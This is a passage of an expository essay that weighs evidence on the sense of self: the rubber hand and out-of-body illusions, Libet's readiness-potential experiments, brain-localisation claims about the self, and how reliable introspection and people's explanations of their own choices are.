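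In *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data. They pointed out that suggestibility also accounted for 9% of the variation after asynchronous stroking, which should produce little illusion. When they subtracted each student's asynchronous rating from the synchronous one, the difference was not significantly related to suggestibility. Even the least suggestible quarter of the students reported the illusion. Ehrsson and colleagues concluded that suggestible people give somewhat higher ratings in general, and that the illusion comes mainly from how the brain combines sight, touch and the sense of where the hand is.

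In *Reply to* Ehrsson and colleagues, Lush and Seth (2022) objected to the subtraction. Subtracting removes the effects of expectation only if people expect the same from both kinds of stroking, and the students had expected more from synchronous stroking. In *What Do Participants Expect to Experience in the Rubber Hand Illusion?*, Reader (2022) found the same in another laboratory. In *Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures*, Lush, Seth and Dienes (2021) reported that people even expect the usual results for drift and for sweating when something threatens the rubber hand. The difference between students' expectations for the two kinds of stroking was about the same at every level of suggestibility. Lush and Seth therefore think that suggestible students produced the expected feeling, while others only gave the expected rating.

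That would explain the data, but it requires two mechanisms, and nobody has shown that the less suggestible students felt nothing. Slater and Ehrsson included the students' stated expectations in a statistical model and found that they made very little difference. The timing of the strokes mattered two to three times as much as either suggestibility or expectation. This makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to expectation but does not rule that out, because ratings given beforehand can miss expectations that people form once the stroking starts.

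Newer experiments have tried to distinguish between the two explanations. Litwin and colleagues compared the rubber hand illusion with a direct suggestion that people could not move their own arm. In 26 people, the experience of the rubber hand shifted further from "object" than the experience of the immobilised arm did from "normal body". However, the two experiences are so different that the suggestion may just have been harder to follow.

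Lanfranco, Chancel and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling visually driven tactile predictions from multisensory integration in body ownership*, reanalysed an experiment in which robots tapped two rubber hands and the participant's hidden hand. The taps on one rubber hand were always in time with those on the real hand, and the taps on the other were 50 to 200 milliseconds out. The 28 participants had to choose which rubber hand felt more like their own. This design separates the ability to pick out the synchronous hand from a general preference for one side. When a screen hid the robot's approach to one of the rubber hands, the participants' preference changed but their ability did not. Such small delays give participants fewer clues about what the experimenter wants. But Lush and Seth had already argued that guesses about this may influence forced choices as well as ratings, and the team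 had excluded 7 of its 35 recruits because their illusion was not strong enough.

A summary of *How participants create illusory experiences to help experimenters* (Lush and colleagues, 2025), which covers four studies and 2,042 people, reports that phenomenological control affected the sounds some people hear when they watch silent moving images, but not classic visual illusions. The rubber hand illusion might resemble either of these. A more direct test is to suggest to highly suggestible people that asynchronous stroking will have the stronger effect, and see whether their experience reverses too. *Reversing the rubber hand illusion with demand characteristics and phenomenological control* sets out such an experiment, but its abstract still has blanks where the results should be. In October 2026, *Norms for a German version of the Phenomenological Control Scale* (Schiltenwolf, Schreiter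 and Lush) still recommended the scale for finding out which psychological effects depend on phenomenological control.

It is well established that synchronous stroking makes people report more ownership than asynchronous stroking, and that suggestible people give higher ratings. Researchers do not yet know how much of the difference between the two kinds of stroking comes from expectation. The evidence so far does not show that suggestibility explains most of the illusion, nor does it rule out suggestion.

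A volunteer who says "I felt the rubber hand was mine" is correct if she had that feeling, whether her brain produced it by combining sight and touch or she produced it in response to a suggestion. A scientist could therefore be wrong about the cause of the feeling without making her statement false. It is false only if she felt nothing of the kind and gave the answer she thought the experimenter wanted.

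### Feeling that you are somewhere else

In 2007 two teams extended the method to the whole body. Henrik Ehrsson, who later defended the rubber hand illusion against Lush, seated volunteers two metres in front of a pair of video cameras and gave them headsets showing the live video, so they saw their own backs. He touched each volunteer's chest with a rod, out of view, while moving another rod towards a point just below the cameras, where the chest of someone sitting there would be. When the movements matched, volunteers reported that they seemed to be sitting behind their own body and looking at it. They also sweated more when he swung a hammer at the space below the cameras after matched touches than after mismatched ones.

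Bigna Lenggenhager and colleagues also showed volunteers their own backs through a headset, but stroked the back that the volunteers could see. Many then felt that the body in front of them was theirs. The researchers next blindfolded the volunteers, moved them backwards and asked them to return to where they had been standing. After seeing and feeling the strokes at the same time, the volunteers went about a quarter of a metre too far forward on average, towards where they had seen the body. Watching a human-sized block instead of a body did not have this effect.

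The two set-ups moved people's felt location in opposite directions. Ehrsson's volunteers felt that they were behind their real body, at the cameras, while Lenggenhager's overshot towards the body they saw in front of them. In both cases the shift was towards the place where sight and touch seemed to coincide. Both teams used mismatched touches as their control, so Lush's concern about expectation applies here too. The volunteers did not have the vivid experience of floating above a bed that people sometimes describe after an accident or operation.

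Olaf Blanke and colleagues produced something much closer to that by accident in 2002. They were treating a 43-year-old woman for epilepsy and had placed electrodes on the surface of her brain to find the source of her seizures. When they passed a weak current through an electrode over the right angular gyrus, towards the back of the brain, she felt she was sinking into the bed or falling from a height. With a stronger current, she said she saw herself from above, lying in bed, but only her legs and lower trunk. Two more stimulations had the same effect, and she felt she was floating about two metres above the bed, close to the ceiling.

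This case shows that stimulating a brain can cause such an experience. Because it involves only one patient, who had epilepsy, it can't show how common these experiences are or that they all have the same cause. The next section considers the separate claim that the self is therefore in that part of the brain.

"I felt that I was up by the ceiling" is a believable report of her experience, but "I was up by the ceiling" is a claim about her location, which can be tested separately. Someone who could really see from up there should be able to read a card lying face up on top of a tall cupboard. Nothing in the case suggests that she saw anything she could not have imagined from her bed.

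### Feeling that you are in control

The sense of agency is the feeling that we are the ones moving our bodies. The leading explanation is that the brain compares what it predicts with what happens. When you reach for a cup, your brain sends commands to the muscles and uses a copy of those commands to predict what you will see and feel. If the prediction matches what you then see and feel, the movement feels like yours. If someone knocks your arm, there is no prediction to match, and it feels as though something has happened to you.

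The same comparison helps explain why it is hard to tickle yourself. In the late 1990s, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues had people move a lever with one hand while a robot copied the movement and stroked their other palm with foam. These strokes tickled less than those the robot made by itself. The strokes tickled more when the robot lagged by a fraction of a second, even though the participants were still causing them.

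A feeling of control can arise even when the person makes no movement. Berger, Coppi and Ehrsson (2023), in *Synchronous motor imagery and visual feedback of finger movement*, found that people susceptible to the rubber hand illusion could experience a moving rubber hand as theirs if they imagined moving a finger in time with it. In 1999 the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had two people share a computer mouse and move a pointer over a page of pictures. One of them was secretly working for the experimenters and sometimes forced the pointer to stop on a particular picture, such as a swan. The other person felt more strongly that he had meant to stop there if he heard "swan" one or five seconds before the stop than if he heard it thirty seconds before or just after. The feeling depended on when the thought came, so matching the senses against a motor command cannot fully explain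 it.

So "It felt as if I did that" may be true when "I did that" is false. The tickling experiment shows that people can also cause something without feeling that it was entirely their own doing. The feeling is normally reliable, because in everyday life someone else is rarely controlling the mouse in secret.

### "Your brain decides before you do"

The best-known evidence for this claim is an experiment that the physiologist Benjamin Libet and colleagues published in 1983. Five participants watched a spot of light travel round a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. They flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it, and afterwards said where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movements. This signal is too faint to see reliably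 in a recording of one movement, so the researchers averaged the recordings of 40 movements at a time, aligned at the moment the muscle became active.

When the participants said they had not planned any of the movements in advance, the build-up began about half a second before the muscle activity. They reported wanting to move only about 200 milliseconds before the muscle activity, on average about 350 milliseconds after the build-up began. If the build-up is the brain preparing a movement it has already chosen, the choice comes before the awareness of it. Libet thought people could still cancel the movement in the last fraction of a second.

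The averaging makes this interpretation doubtful. If you lived behind a low sea wall and recorded the water level only in the minute before each wave came over it, the average of your recordings would show the water rising steadily towards the top. But a flood wasn't already certain when the water began to rise. Plenty of other waves started to rise in the same way but fell back, and you have no recordings of them.

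In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that something similar happens in Libet's task. In their model, a quantity *x* changes at every small time step Δ*t* by

(*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

Here *I* is a weak, constant push towards moving, which comes from the person's agreement to move at some point. The term *kx* is a leak that pulls *x* back down, and *cξ* is random noise. The person moves shortly after *x* happens to cross a threshold. The average of many runs, lined up at the movement, has the shape of a readiness potential, even though no single run has to contain a decision half a second before the movement.

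Schurger and colleagues also tested a new prediction. They asked people to do Libet's task but sometimes interrupted them with a click, which was the cue to move as fast as possible. If the signal drifts up and down at random, people should respond fastest when it is already near the threshold at the time of the click. The fastest responses did follow a build-up that had started before the click, although nobody could have been preparing for a click at an unpredictable time. This supports the model but does not prove that it explains every readiness potential. Some of the build-up could still be specific preparation for the movement.

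Supporters of the claim also cite a brain-scanning study that Chun Siong Soon and colleagues published in 2008. Several seconds before people were aware of choosing, patterns of brain activity predicted whether they would press a left or a right button. The predictions were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. We would expect this result if the activity slightly favoured one button, but a finished decision that the scanner measured poorly might also produce it, so the study does not settle whether people had already decided.

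These claims are easier to assess without the word "decide". There is good evidence that, at least for pointless hand movements, brain activity that helps predict the movement begins before people report wanting to make it. It hasn't been established that the movement is already settled by then, and Schurger's model gives good reason to doubt it. Even the better-supported claim depends on people noticing when the wish began and reading a moving clock accurately, which is difficult to check.

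The claim "Your brain decides before you do" also treats you and your brain as separate decision-makers. This requires the premise that a decision is yours only if your conscious awareness starts it. Most physicalists would reject that premise, because they think you make decisions *by* having your brain do certain things. On their view, a decision that began in your brain before you noticed it would still be yours. The claim, as people usually mean it, is therefore not an established fact. An experiment on flexing a wrist is also weak evidence about longer deliberation, such as spending three weeks deciding whether to take a job.

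### Losing one part of the sense of self

In *The Varieties of Selflessness* (2020), the philosopher Raphaël Millière argued that the sense of self does not come and go all at once, which suggests that it is not a single feeling. He distinguished six things that writers mean by "self-consciousness", including awareness of one's body as one's own, awareness of being located somewhere, and thoughts about oneself. He used clinical cases, dreams, meditation and drug experiences to argue that each can be missing while a person is still conscious.

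Bodily self-consciousness can fail while other forms of self-consciousness remain. After a stroke, some patients insist that their left arm belongs to somebody else, yet they know where they are and can talk about their own lives. In some dreams, people seem to watch a scene from a particular spot without having a body there. Thoughts about oneself can also stop while bodily feelings continue, as when an experienced meditator attends only to her breathing. Someone who says "I lost my sense of self" may therefore be describing any of several different experiences.

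The evidence for these separations is uneven. A doctor can examine a patient who disowns an arm, but a dream or drug experience is usually over by the time anyone describes it. Millière also thinks there is preliminary evidence of experiences in which all six are missing, mostly from people who have taken powerful psychedelics. Such experiences are much harder to establish. If nothing in the experience seemed to be about the person having it, it is puzzling how she can later remember it as something that happened to her. Millière replies that the person may remember what the experience was like and work out afterwards that it must have been hers.

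Other writers would say that even then she had a self. *The self, its body and its brain* (Overgaard, Preston and Aspell, 2023) treats the most basic self as just the point of view that any experience has. By that definition, no report of a conscious experience could count as a report of having no self. Millière and Overgaard's team could accept the same reports and still disagree over whether to call the experience "selfless". Millière warns that such disagreements will stay about words until people say which sense of self-consciousness they mean.

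These experiments and cases are evidence of when people *feel* that they have a body, a location and control. Marchetti (2024), in *The self and conscious experience*, argues that researchers who alter these feelings tend to treat them as components of the self, when they may be products of conscious experience that themselves need explaining. Objective measures such as sweating or drift do not avoid the problem because, as Overgaard and colleagues point out, researchers can learn that these measures relate to ownership only by checking them against what people say they feel.

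These findings support a conclusion about what a self *is* only if we add a premise connecting the two. Some philosophers argue that if the brain can so easily misrepresent the self's body and location, the self is only something the brain represents. This argument belongs with the claim that there is no self. But the woman who felt that she was floating near the ceiling could believe that she is an organism, and say that it was in bed and briefly mistaken about where it was. She could say the same about a soul if she believes that she is one, and Blanke's electrodes would not show her which belief is right.

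## Claims that the self is in a particular part of the brain

The woman who felt that she was floating near the ceiling had an electrode over her right angular gyrus, so someone might conclude that her self is there. Others have put the self elsewhere. In Scientific American's *How the Brain Creates Your Physical Sense of Self*, the neurologist Josef Parvizi remarks that the default mode network "has kind of been baptized as the center for the sense of self". Stanford Medicine's *Where in the brain is my sense of self?* (Goldman, 2023) presented Parvizi's study of a different region as news of where "that interesting character called 'I'" lives.

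A claim that the self is in a particular part of the brain may mean that the region is active when people think about themselves, that people need the region to have a sense of self, or that the region could produce a sense of self on its own. Brain scans can support a claim about activity. To find out whether people need a region, researchers have to study someone who has lost it. Nobody has observed a region working without the rest of a brain, so there is no direct evidence that any region could produce a sense of self on its own.

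### Judging adjectives in a scanner

In the usual experiment, people lie in a scanner and judge whether adjectives describe them. Levorsen, Aoki and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Cognitive Processes in the mPFC during Self-Thinking*, ran a typical version with 35 students in Japan. A word such as "honest" or "greedy" appeared for two seconds. Depending on the block, the students judged whether the word described them, whether it described a close friend, or whether it was positive or negative. The scanner tracks blood oxygen, which changes when nerve cells are more active. Every block involves reading a word and answering a question, so subtracting the activity in the other blocks from the activity in the self blocks should leave the activity specific to thinking about oneself.

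The regions that usually stand out are the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and the posteromedial cortex, towards the back of the head. Both lie along the midline, where the two halves of the brain face each other, and contain hubs of the default mode network.

Araujo, Kaplan and Damasio (2013), in *Cortical Midline Structures and Autobiographical-Self Processes*, pooled the results of 28 publications that used this task. The "other person" ranged from George W. Bush to the participant's own mother. Compared with control tasks such as counting the syllables in a word, judging oneself and judging someone else both engaged the medial prefrontal cortex and the posteromedial cortex. In direct comparisons, the medial prefrontal cortex responded more to judgements about oneself, but most of the differences in the posteromedial cortex were stronger responses to judgements about the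 other person.

The claim that midline cortex responds only to the self is false, but there is good evidence that the medial prefrontal cortex responds more, on average, when people judge their own traits than when they judge other people's. The reason for the difference is less clear. Araujo and colleagues point out that people have more memories of themselves than of anyone else, can probably retrieve them more easily, and may feel more strongly about their own traits. They also cite an experiment in which medial prefrontal activity was no greater for oneself than for someone close, although their pooled results did show a difference.

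Regions outside the midline also respond. *Self-referential belief shares common neural correlates with general belief* reports that statements about oneself produced more activity than statements about others in the medial prefrontal cortex, the neighbouring anterior cingulate and the cerebellum. *Intrinsic Connectivity Networks in the Self- and Other-Referential Processing* adds the temporal lobes, the insula and several regions beneath the cortex. If extra activity were enough to locate the self, the self would be in all of these places.

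### Why activation does not identify the self

The midline regions are also active in many other tasks. *Cortical Gradients Support Mental Time Travel into the Past and Future*, a meta-analysis, finds activity in both regions when people remember events from their own lives. That could still count as thinking about oneself, but Levorsen and colleagues also list moral reasoning, creativity and navigation among these tasks.

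Two tasks can activate the same brain region for different reasons, so Levorsen and colleagues compared the fine pattern of activity across neighbouring cubes of tissue, each 3 mm wide. They also asked the students to say how a picture made them feel and to recall an event from their past. In the medial prefrontal cortex, the pattern for judging oneself resembled the patterns for judging a friend, reporting a feeling and remembering an event, but a computer program could still tell the tasks apart. Each of these three other tasks accounted for a part of the self-judgement pattern that the other two did not. The researchers suggest that the region gathers information for any judgement that depends on what is in a person's mind rather than on what is in front of them.

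Neuroscientists call it *reverse inference* when someone uses a brain scan to infer what a person was thinking. For example, someone might argue, "This region is active in self-related tasks, and it was active just now, so the person was thinking about herself." The argument is weaker the more often the region is active during other tasks.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that half of all tasks are self-related, and that a region is active in 80% of those and in 40% of the others. Out of 200 tasks, 100 are self-related and 80 of these activate the region. So do 40 of the other 100. If all we know is that the region was active, the probability that the task was self-related is 80 out of 120, or

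(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.67

We started at 0.5, so we have learned something from the scan. But if the other tasks activate the region 70% of the time, the probability is 80 out of 150, or 0.53, and we have learned almost nothing. The region responds to self-related tasks equally often in both cases, so an experimenter who tested only those tasks would see no difference between them.

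The probability also depends on the starting figure. If only one task in ten is self-related, it is 0.18 even with the lower rate of 40%. A region can therefore be active in most self-related tasks even though most of the tasks that activate it are not self-related.

If researchers found a brain region that was active in every self-related task and in no others, they could reliably tell from a scan that someone was thinking about herself. But to conclude that this region *is* her self, they would also have to assume that a self is whatever the brain does when a person thinks about herself, and no scan supports that assumption.

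### A man who lost three of the proposed locations

Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012), in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula, Anterior Cingulate*, tested a 57-year-old man they call R. In 1980, a herpes infection destroyed about 90% of his insula and 99% of his anterior cingulate. It also damaged much of his medial prefrontal cortex, especially on the right, and both hippocampi, which left him with severe amnesia. Scientists had proposed that the insula, the anterior cingulate and the medial prefrontal cortex were critical for self-awareness. If so, R should have had very little self-awareness.

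An experimenter pretended to brush something off R's nose and secretly left black eye shadow on it. Fifteen minutes later R sat down in front of a mirror, wiped the eye shadow off and said, "I wonder how that got there?" He picked himself out of ordinary photographs without a mistake, even though some were taken decades after his memory failed. Like other people, he felt more ticklish when someone else tickled him than when he tickled himself. When he rated his own personality twice, a year apart, his answers were slightly more consistent than those of 53 healthy people. When asked what it was like to be him, he described himself as a normal person with a bad memory.

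His self-knowledge did have gaps. When the researchers cropped the photographs to show only the face, he recognised himself in just half of them. He rated himself as introverted, as he had been before his illness, but his mother and sister said he had become outgoing. He also insisted that he could smell. He could not detect a lemon while blindfolded, but once he saw it he said he could smell it, and explained that "sight makes things easier."

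One patient is enough to refute the claim that everybody needs a particular region, if he really lacks it. R almost completely lacks the insula and the anterior cingulate. About a tenth of his insula remained, but most of it looked abnormal, and its activity was not coordinated with the regions that normally work with it. It is hard to believe that so little tissue could have supported everything he could do. Other parts of his brain may have taken over during the three decades before the tests, though his caregivers thought that his basic self-awareness was intact within two weeks of the injury. Even if they did take over, the original regions were not indispensable.

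The case is weaker evidence about the medial prefrontal cortex, because R kept more of it on the left. It does not show that people can do without the default mode network, because the posterior regions of R's network were intact and still working together. It also does not show that frontal regions contribute nothing. According to *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury*, damage to the outer side of the prefrontal cortex is associated with poorer awareness of one's own cognitive problems. A patient with this damage knows who she is but may be wrong about how well she can plan her day.

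### Stimulating the precuneus

A scan shows which brain areas are active during an experience, while applying an electric current to an area can show whether changing its activity changes the experience. In 2018 Parvizi met a man whose epileptic seizures made him feel disconnected from himself and began in the anterior precuneus, a small area between the two halves of the brain. Parvizi, Dian Lyu and colleagues then studied eight more patients whose seizures started elsewhere but who already had electrodes in the anterior precuneus. They reported the results in *Causal evidence for the processing of bodily self in the anterior precuneus* (2023).

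In all nine patients, stimulating particular sites in the anterior precuneus changed how they experienced their body or its place in space. Patients described floating, dizziness and a sense of detachment. Stimulating other posteromedial sites did not have this effect (Lyu and Parvizi, 2023). The effective sites were connected with the default mode network but lay outside it. The evidence is what patients said, and Henrik Ehrsson told Scientific American that he would like to see behavioural tests as well. But he added that his own group had found activity in the same area during an out-of-body illusion, which is independent support.

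*Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization in the Human* (Lyu, Allen and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 660 sites in 63 patients. Stimulation changed what patients felt at only about 9% of the sites in the default mode network, compared with 68% of those in a network that helps prepare the body for action. This makes the default mode network an unlikely source of the feeling of having a body. The result is much weaker evidence about the narrative self, because a current that lasts a second or two might not disturb a patient's life story, and a patient reporting what she feels may not notice a small change in how she thinks of her own character.

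A site's connections mattered more than its exact location. Stimulating one site could make a patient feel something while stimulating another less than 5 mm away did nothing, and the effective sites tended to have stronger connections with the back of the insula. But those connections cannot be the only route to bodily feeling, because R had lost almost all of that area and was still ticklish.

There is good evidence that the anterior precuneus helps produce the normal feeling of being in one's body, at least in people like these patients. This does not show that the feeling is located there, just as stopping the water in a garden hose by standing on it does not show that the water comes from that spot. The woman who felt herself floating near the ceiling had a current applied to a different region, the angular gyrus. Both regions could be parts of a larger system that keeps track of the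 body.

### The default mode network under psychedelics

People sometimes say that psychedelic drugs switch off the default mode network and that the self disappears with it, but the evidence from brain scans is inconsistent. Some early studies seemed to support the claim, reporting that activity in different parts of the network became less synchronised. But when two research groups mapped how strongly each part of the cortex was connected with the rest of the brain under LSD and psilocybin, their maps were nearly opposite.

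To reduce such differences, Girn, Doss and colleagues collected the original scans from 11 datasets and processed them all in the same way for *An international mega-analysis of psychedelic drug effects on brain circuit function* (2026). The scans came from 267 people who had taken psilocybin, LSD, mescaline, DMT or ayahuasca, which is a large sample for this field. *What fMRI studies say about the nature of the psychedelic effect* reviews 71 studies, but many of them probably describe the same volunteers.

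The most reliable change was that the default mode network and a frontoparietal network involved in control became more synchronised with networks for vision, touch and movement. The evidence that regions within the default mode network became less synchronised with each other was weak and varied between drugs, although one of the network's three subdivisions showed a clearer reduction. Girn and colleagues think earlier work may have overestimated this effect, but they also measured it differently from most earlier teams. Their datasets varied in dose and timing, and people tend to move their heads more under these drugs, which can distort a scan.

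These results support the claim that psychedelics change how the default mode network interacts with other networks. They do not support the claim that psychedelics switch the network off, partly because synchrony is different from the amount of activity. They also do not show that the changes make people lose their sense of self, because the main comparison was between drug and placebo, and someone on LSD may see patterns on the ceiling as well as feel that she has dissolved. To connect a change in the network with one of these experiences, researchers would have to show that the change is stronger in people who have that experience than in people who took the same dose and did not.

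### Which self is supposed to be there?

*Meditation and interoception* (Gibson, 2024) locates the narrative self in the default mode network. It locates the "experiential self", which covers moment-to-moment awareness, embodiment and agency, in the insula and the salience network, a set of regions that includes the anterior cingulate. Distinguishing the two is an improvement on "The self is the default mode network" because it specifies which self is meant.

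The first half of the claim is reasonable if it means that people use the default mode network when they recall their past or judge their own character. But R's picture of himself seems to have stopped changing because he could no longer form memories, so keeping a life story up to date takes more than midline cortex. The brain regions a person uses to tell her story are also not the story itself, just as the regions a novelist uses are not the novel. The second half is harder to defend, because R had lost nearly all of his insula and anterior cingulate but could still feel a tickle and tell when he was in control of a movement.

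None of these experiments locates the minimal self. A student is the subject of an experience both when she judges whether her friend is greedy and when she judges whether she is greedy herself. Subtracting one scan from the other removes whatever they have in common, including her point of view. Marchetti similarly objects that researchers in such experiments study how the self affects information processing and take the self for granted.

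If "self" means the whole person, "The self is the default mode network" is false on most views, because the network is part of the person. A philosopher who thinks that people are brains, or parts of brains, could disagree, but would need an argument for that view in addition to evidence from brain scans. The claim is most promising if "self" means a self-model, because the brain must represent the body and researchers can look for the regions that do so. The evidence so far suggests that several connected regions each represent different things about the person.

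Goldman would have been correct to announce that a current in the anterior precuneus can make people feel detached from their bodies. To conclude that "I" lives there, we would have to assume that a person is whatever gives her the feeling of having a body. But while the current disturbed that feeling, the patient was still there and could describe the change to the doctors.

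## What people can and cannot get wrong about their own minds

The patients with electrodes in the anterior precuneus told their doctors that they felt detached from their bodies, and the doctors believed them. That was reasonable, because people usually know better than anyone else what they are feeling. Philosophers call this special standing *first-person authority*. It is much stronger for some statements than for others. Suppose a woman who has just bought a kettle makes four statements:

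- "I exist."
- "I am in pain."
- "I am shy."
- "I chose it because of the price."

She can't be wrong when she makes the first claim. She is almost certainly right about the second, if she is sincere and the pain is strong. Her friends might have good grounds for disputing the third, which is about one of her traits. The fourth is a claim about cause and effect, and she could be wrong about it if she would have bought the same kettle at twice the price. The order of the last two can be reversed, because people know some of their traits less well than they know their reasons for a simple purchase.

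### Why "I exist" is true whenever you say it

In his *Meditations* of 1641, Descartes set aside every belief he could find a reason to doubt. He imagined a powerful deceiver who made him wrong about the sky, other people and his own hands. But the deceiver could not make him wrong about his own existence, because there has to be someone to deceive. Descartes concluded that "I exist" is true every time he says or thinks it. Philosophers call this argument the *cogito*, from the Latin for "I think".

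Although you might never have existed, you can't say "I exist" falsely, because you have to exist to say anything. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks this kind of certainty is easy to get. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (Schwitzgebel, 2007), he points out that "I'm speaking" is true whenever someone says it aloud, and "I'm holding two flags" is true whenever someone signals it in semaphore. Neither person has to look inward to get it right, so the certainty of "I exist" does not show that people are good at observing their own minds.

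The thought "I exist" tells us very little about what we are, since it would be true whether an organism or a soul was thinking it. Descartes needed further premises to argue that he was immaterial. The eighteenth-century physicist Georg Lichtenberg objected even to the "I". He thought Descartes was entitled only to "There is thinking", on the model of "There is lightning". This objection has little force if "I" means the whole person, because there plainly is a person talking, but it is more serious if "I" means an inner subject distinct from the thoughts.

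### Being wrong about who

After a road accident, you might see a broken arm and say "My arm is broken" when the arm belongs to the passenger beside you. Ludwig Wittgenstein used this example in the 1930s. You are right that somebody's arm is broken but wrong about whose it is. You can't make this mistake about a pain you feel, because you don't first notice a pain and then work out whose it is.

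The claim "I see a canary" may be false because the bird is a goldfinch, but not because you have mistaken someone else for yourself. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, who gave this example, named this feature *immunity to error through misidentification* in 1968. It rules out only that one kind of error, and it depends on how you know. If you can feel that your legs are crossed, you can't be wrong about whose legs they seem to be from the inside, but if you are looking in the mirror of a crowded dance studio, you may be looking at someone else's.

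Some people with schizophrenia say that certain thoughts in their minds belong to another person. A few philosophers take this to show that someone can be aware of a thought but mistaken about whose it is. The usual reply is that the patient denies producing the thought but does not doubt that it is occurring in her own mind. On this view, she has lost the sense of agency for the thought but kept at least part of the sense of ownership.

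Shoemaker's point explains why "I am in pain" can't pick out the wrong person, but it doesn't guarantee that what the person feels is pain.

### How well people know their present experience

Schwitzgebel thinks people make large mistakes about their present experience, even when they are calm and paying attention. One of his examples uses a test Daniel Dennett devised. A person looks at a point straight ahead, holds a playing card they haven't seen at arm's length just outside their field of view, and moves it slowly towards the centre. Most people are surprised by how close to the centre the card has to be before they can name it. We see fine detail only in an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length.

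The card tests eyesight, and Schwitzgebel accepts that the brain might fill in the rest of the scene so that we experience it as sharp. But he has also asked people about the experience itself. Most say at first that they see a wide area clearly at any one moment, such as a square foot of desk. He then asks them to attend to one part of the scene while looking elsewhere. After some practice, most decide that the clear area is tiny and moves around quickly. He suspects they were wrong at first because they looked straight at an object, such as a stapler, whenever they wondered whether it looked clear. Even if they were right at first and the exercise misled them, they still misjudged their own experience once.

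Professional philosophers do no better at describing their own thinking. At a summer seminar in 2002, a group of them spent a week discussing, among other things, whether a thought has a feel of its own, beyond any mental images, inner speech and emotions that come with it. At the end, 17 believed that it does and eight did not. Some of this disagreement may be about words, although Schwitzgebel doubts it. If the disagreement is real, either the two groups have very different minds or some of the philosophers were wrong about what their own thinking is like.

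People can fail to notice even their own moods. Schwitzgebel's wife sometimes tells him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes. He sincerely looks inward and finds no anger, but he says she is usually right, because she reads his face better than he introspects. One could reply that he was angry but didn't feel it, so he was right about his experience. Schwitzgebel thinks this can't be true every time.

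A common defence of introspection is that we can't be wrong about how things *seem*. Schwitzgebel answers that "seems" has two uses. "It seems to me that the government will lose the election" gives a cautious opinion. "The top line seems longer" describes a visual experience, and that description may be mistaken. If someone tells you that a drawing contains an illusion, you may be unsure whether one line looks longer to you or you only expect it to. A volunteer in a rubber hand experiment who has guessed what she is supposed to feel could be equally unsure, and might sincerely misdescribe her experience.

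None of this makes "I am in pain" doubtful when the speaker has a broken leg. Schwitzgebel agrees that it is hard to go badly wrong about a vivid pain, and he considers such judgements about as secure as seeing that there is paper in your hands. He objects that optimists about introspection treat them as typical. A mild pain can be hard to tell from an itch, and a footballer may sincerely deny that he is hurt. *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, a reply to one of his later books, grants for the sake of argument that people often misjudge their experience and examines what follows. If they do, our trust in a claim about the self should depend on what the claim is about. "My head hurts" deserves a great deal of trust, but "Every experience I have includes a faint feeling of being me" deserves much less, because people who have looked carefully for such a feeling disagree about whether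 it is there. Illusionists about consciousness go further than Schwitzgebel and hold that introspection misleads us about whether experience has the felt qualities it seems to have.

### "I chose it because of the price"

The classic evidence against people's explanations of their own choices is in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by Nisbett and Wilson (1977). In one study, interviewers in a shop asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair furthest to the right almost four times as often as the pair furthest to the left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

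In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Memorising the relevant pairs raised the frequency of answers such as "Tide" from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the words they had learned. They explained their answers by saying that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box. When the experimenters suggested that the words might have had an effect, about a third agreed, but for some answers far more students agreed than could have been influenced.

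Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. They argued that we explain our own behaviour much as an onlooker would, by picking a cause that sounds plausible. We are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it is something like an item's position on a table. Patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected sometimes invent explanations in a similar way.

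The stocking study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although they add that they were bad at predicting which influences would work. The effect of position also shows up only in the group. About a quarter of the people would have picked the pair on the right even if position had made no difference, so nobody can say which individuals it influenced. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the study tested whether people know the causes of their decision, when the proper object of introspection is the deciding itself. A woman who remembers feeling the fabric and thinking it was fine may be right about that, even if she is wrong that she chose the pair because of its fabric.

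Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect individuals' mistakes about their own choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the person the photograph they had *not* chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. Including switches that people said afterwards they had noticed, the figure was no more than 26%. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

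The people who missed a switch explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman might give dark hair as the reason. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Hall and colleagues (2010) found a similar effect in *Magic at the Marketplace*, where they secretly swapped jams and teas that people had just chosen. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jam changed from cinnamon-apple to bitter grapefruit.

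These experiments show that a person can sincerely and confidently give a false reason for a choice, but not that most reasons are false. Some participants who were handed the wrong photograph gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as the woman's smile, when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. Those reasons must have come from the original choice. It is also much easier to lose track of which of two strangers you pointed at than which house you bought.

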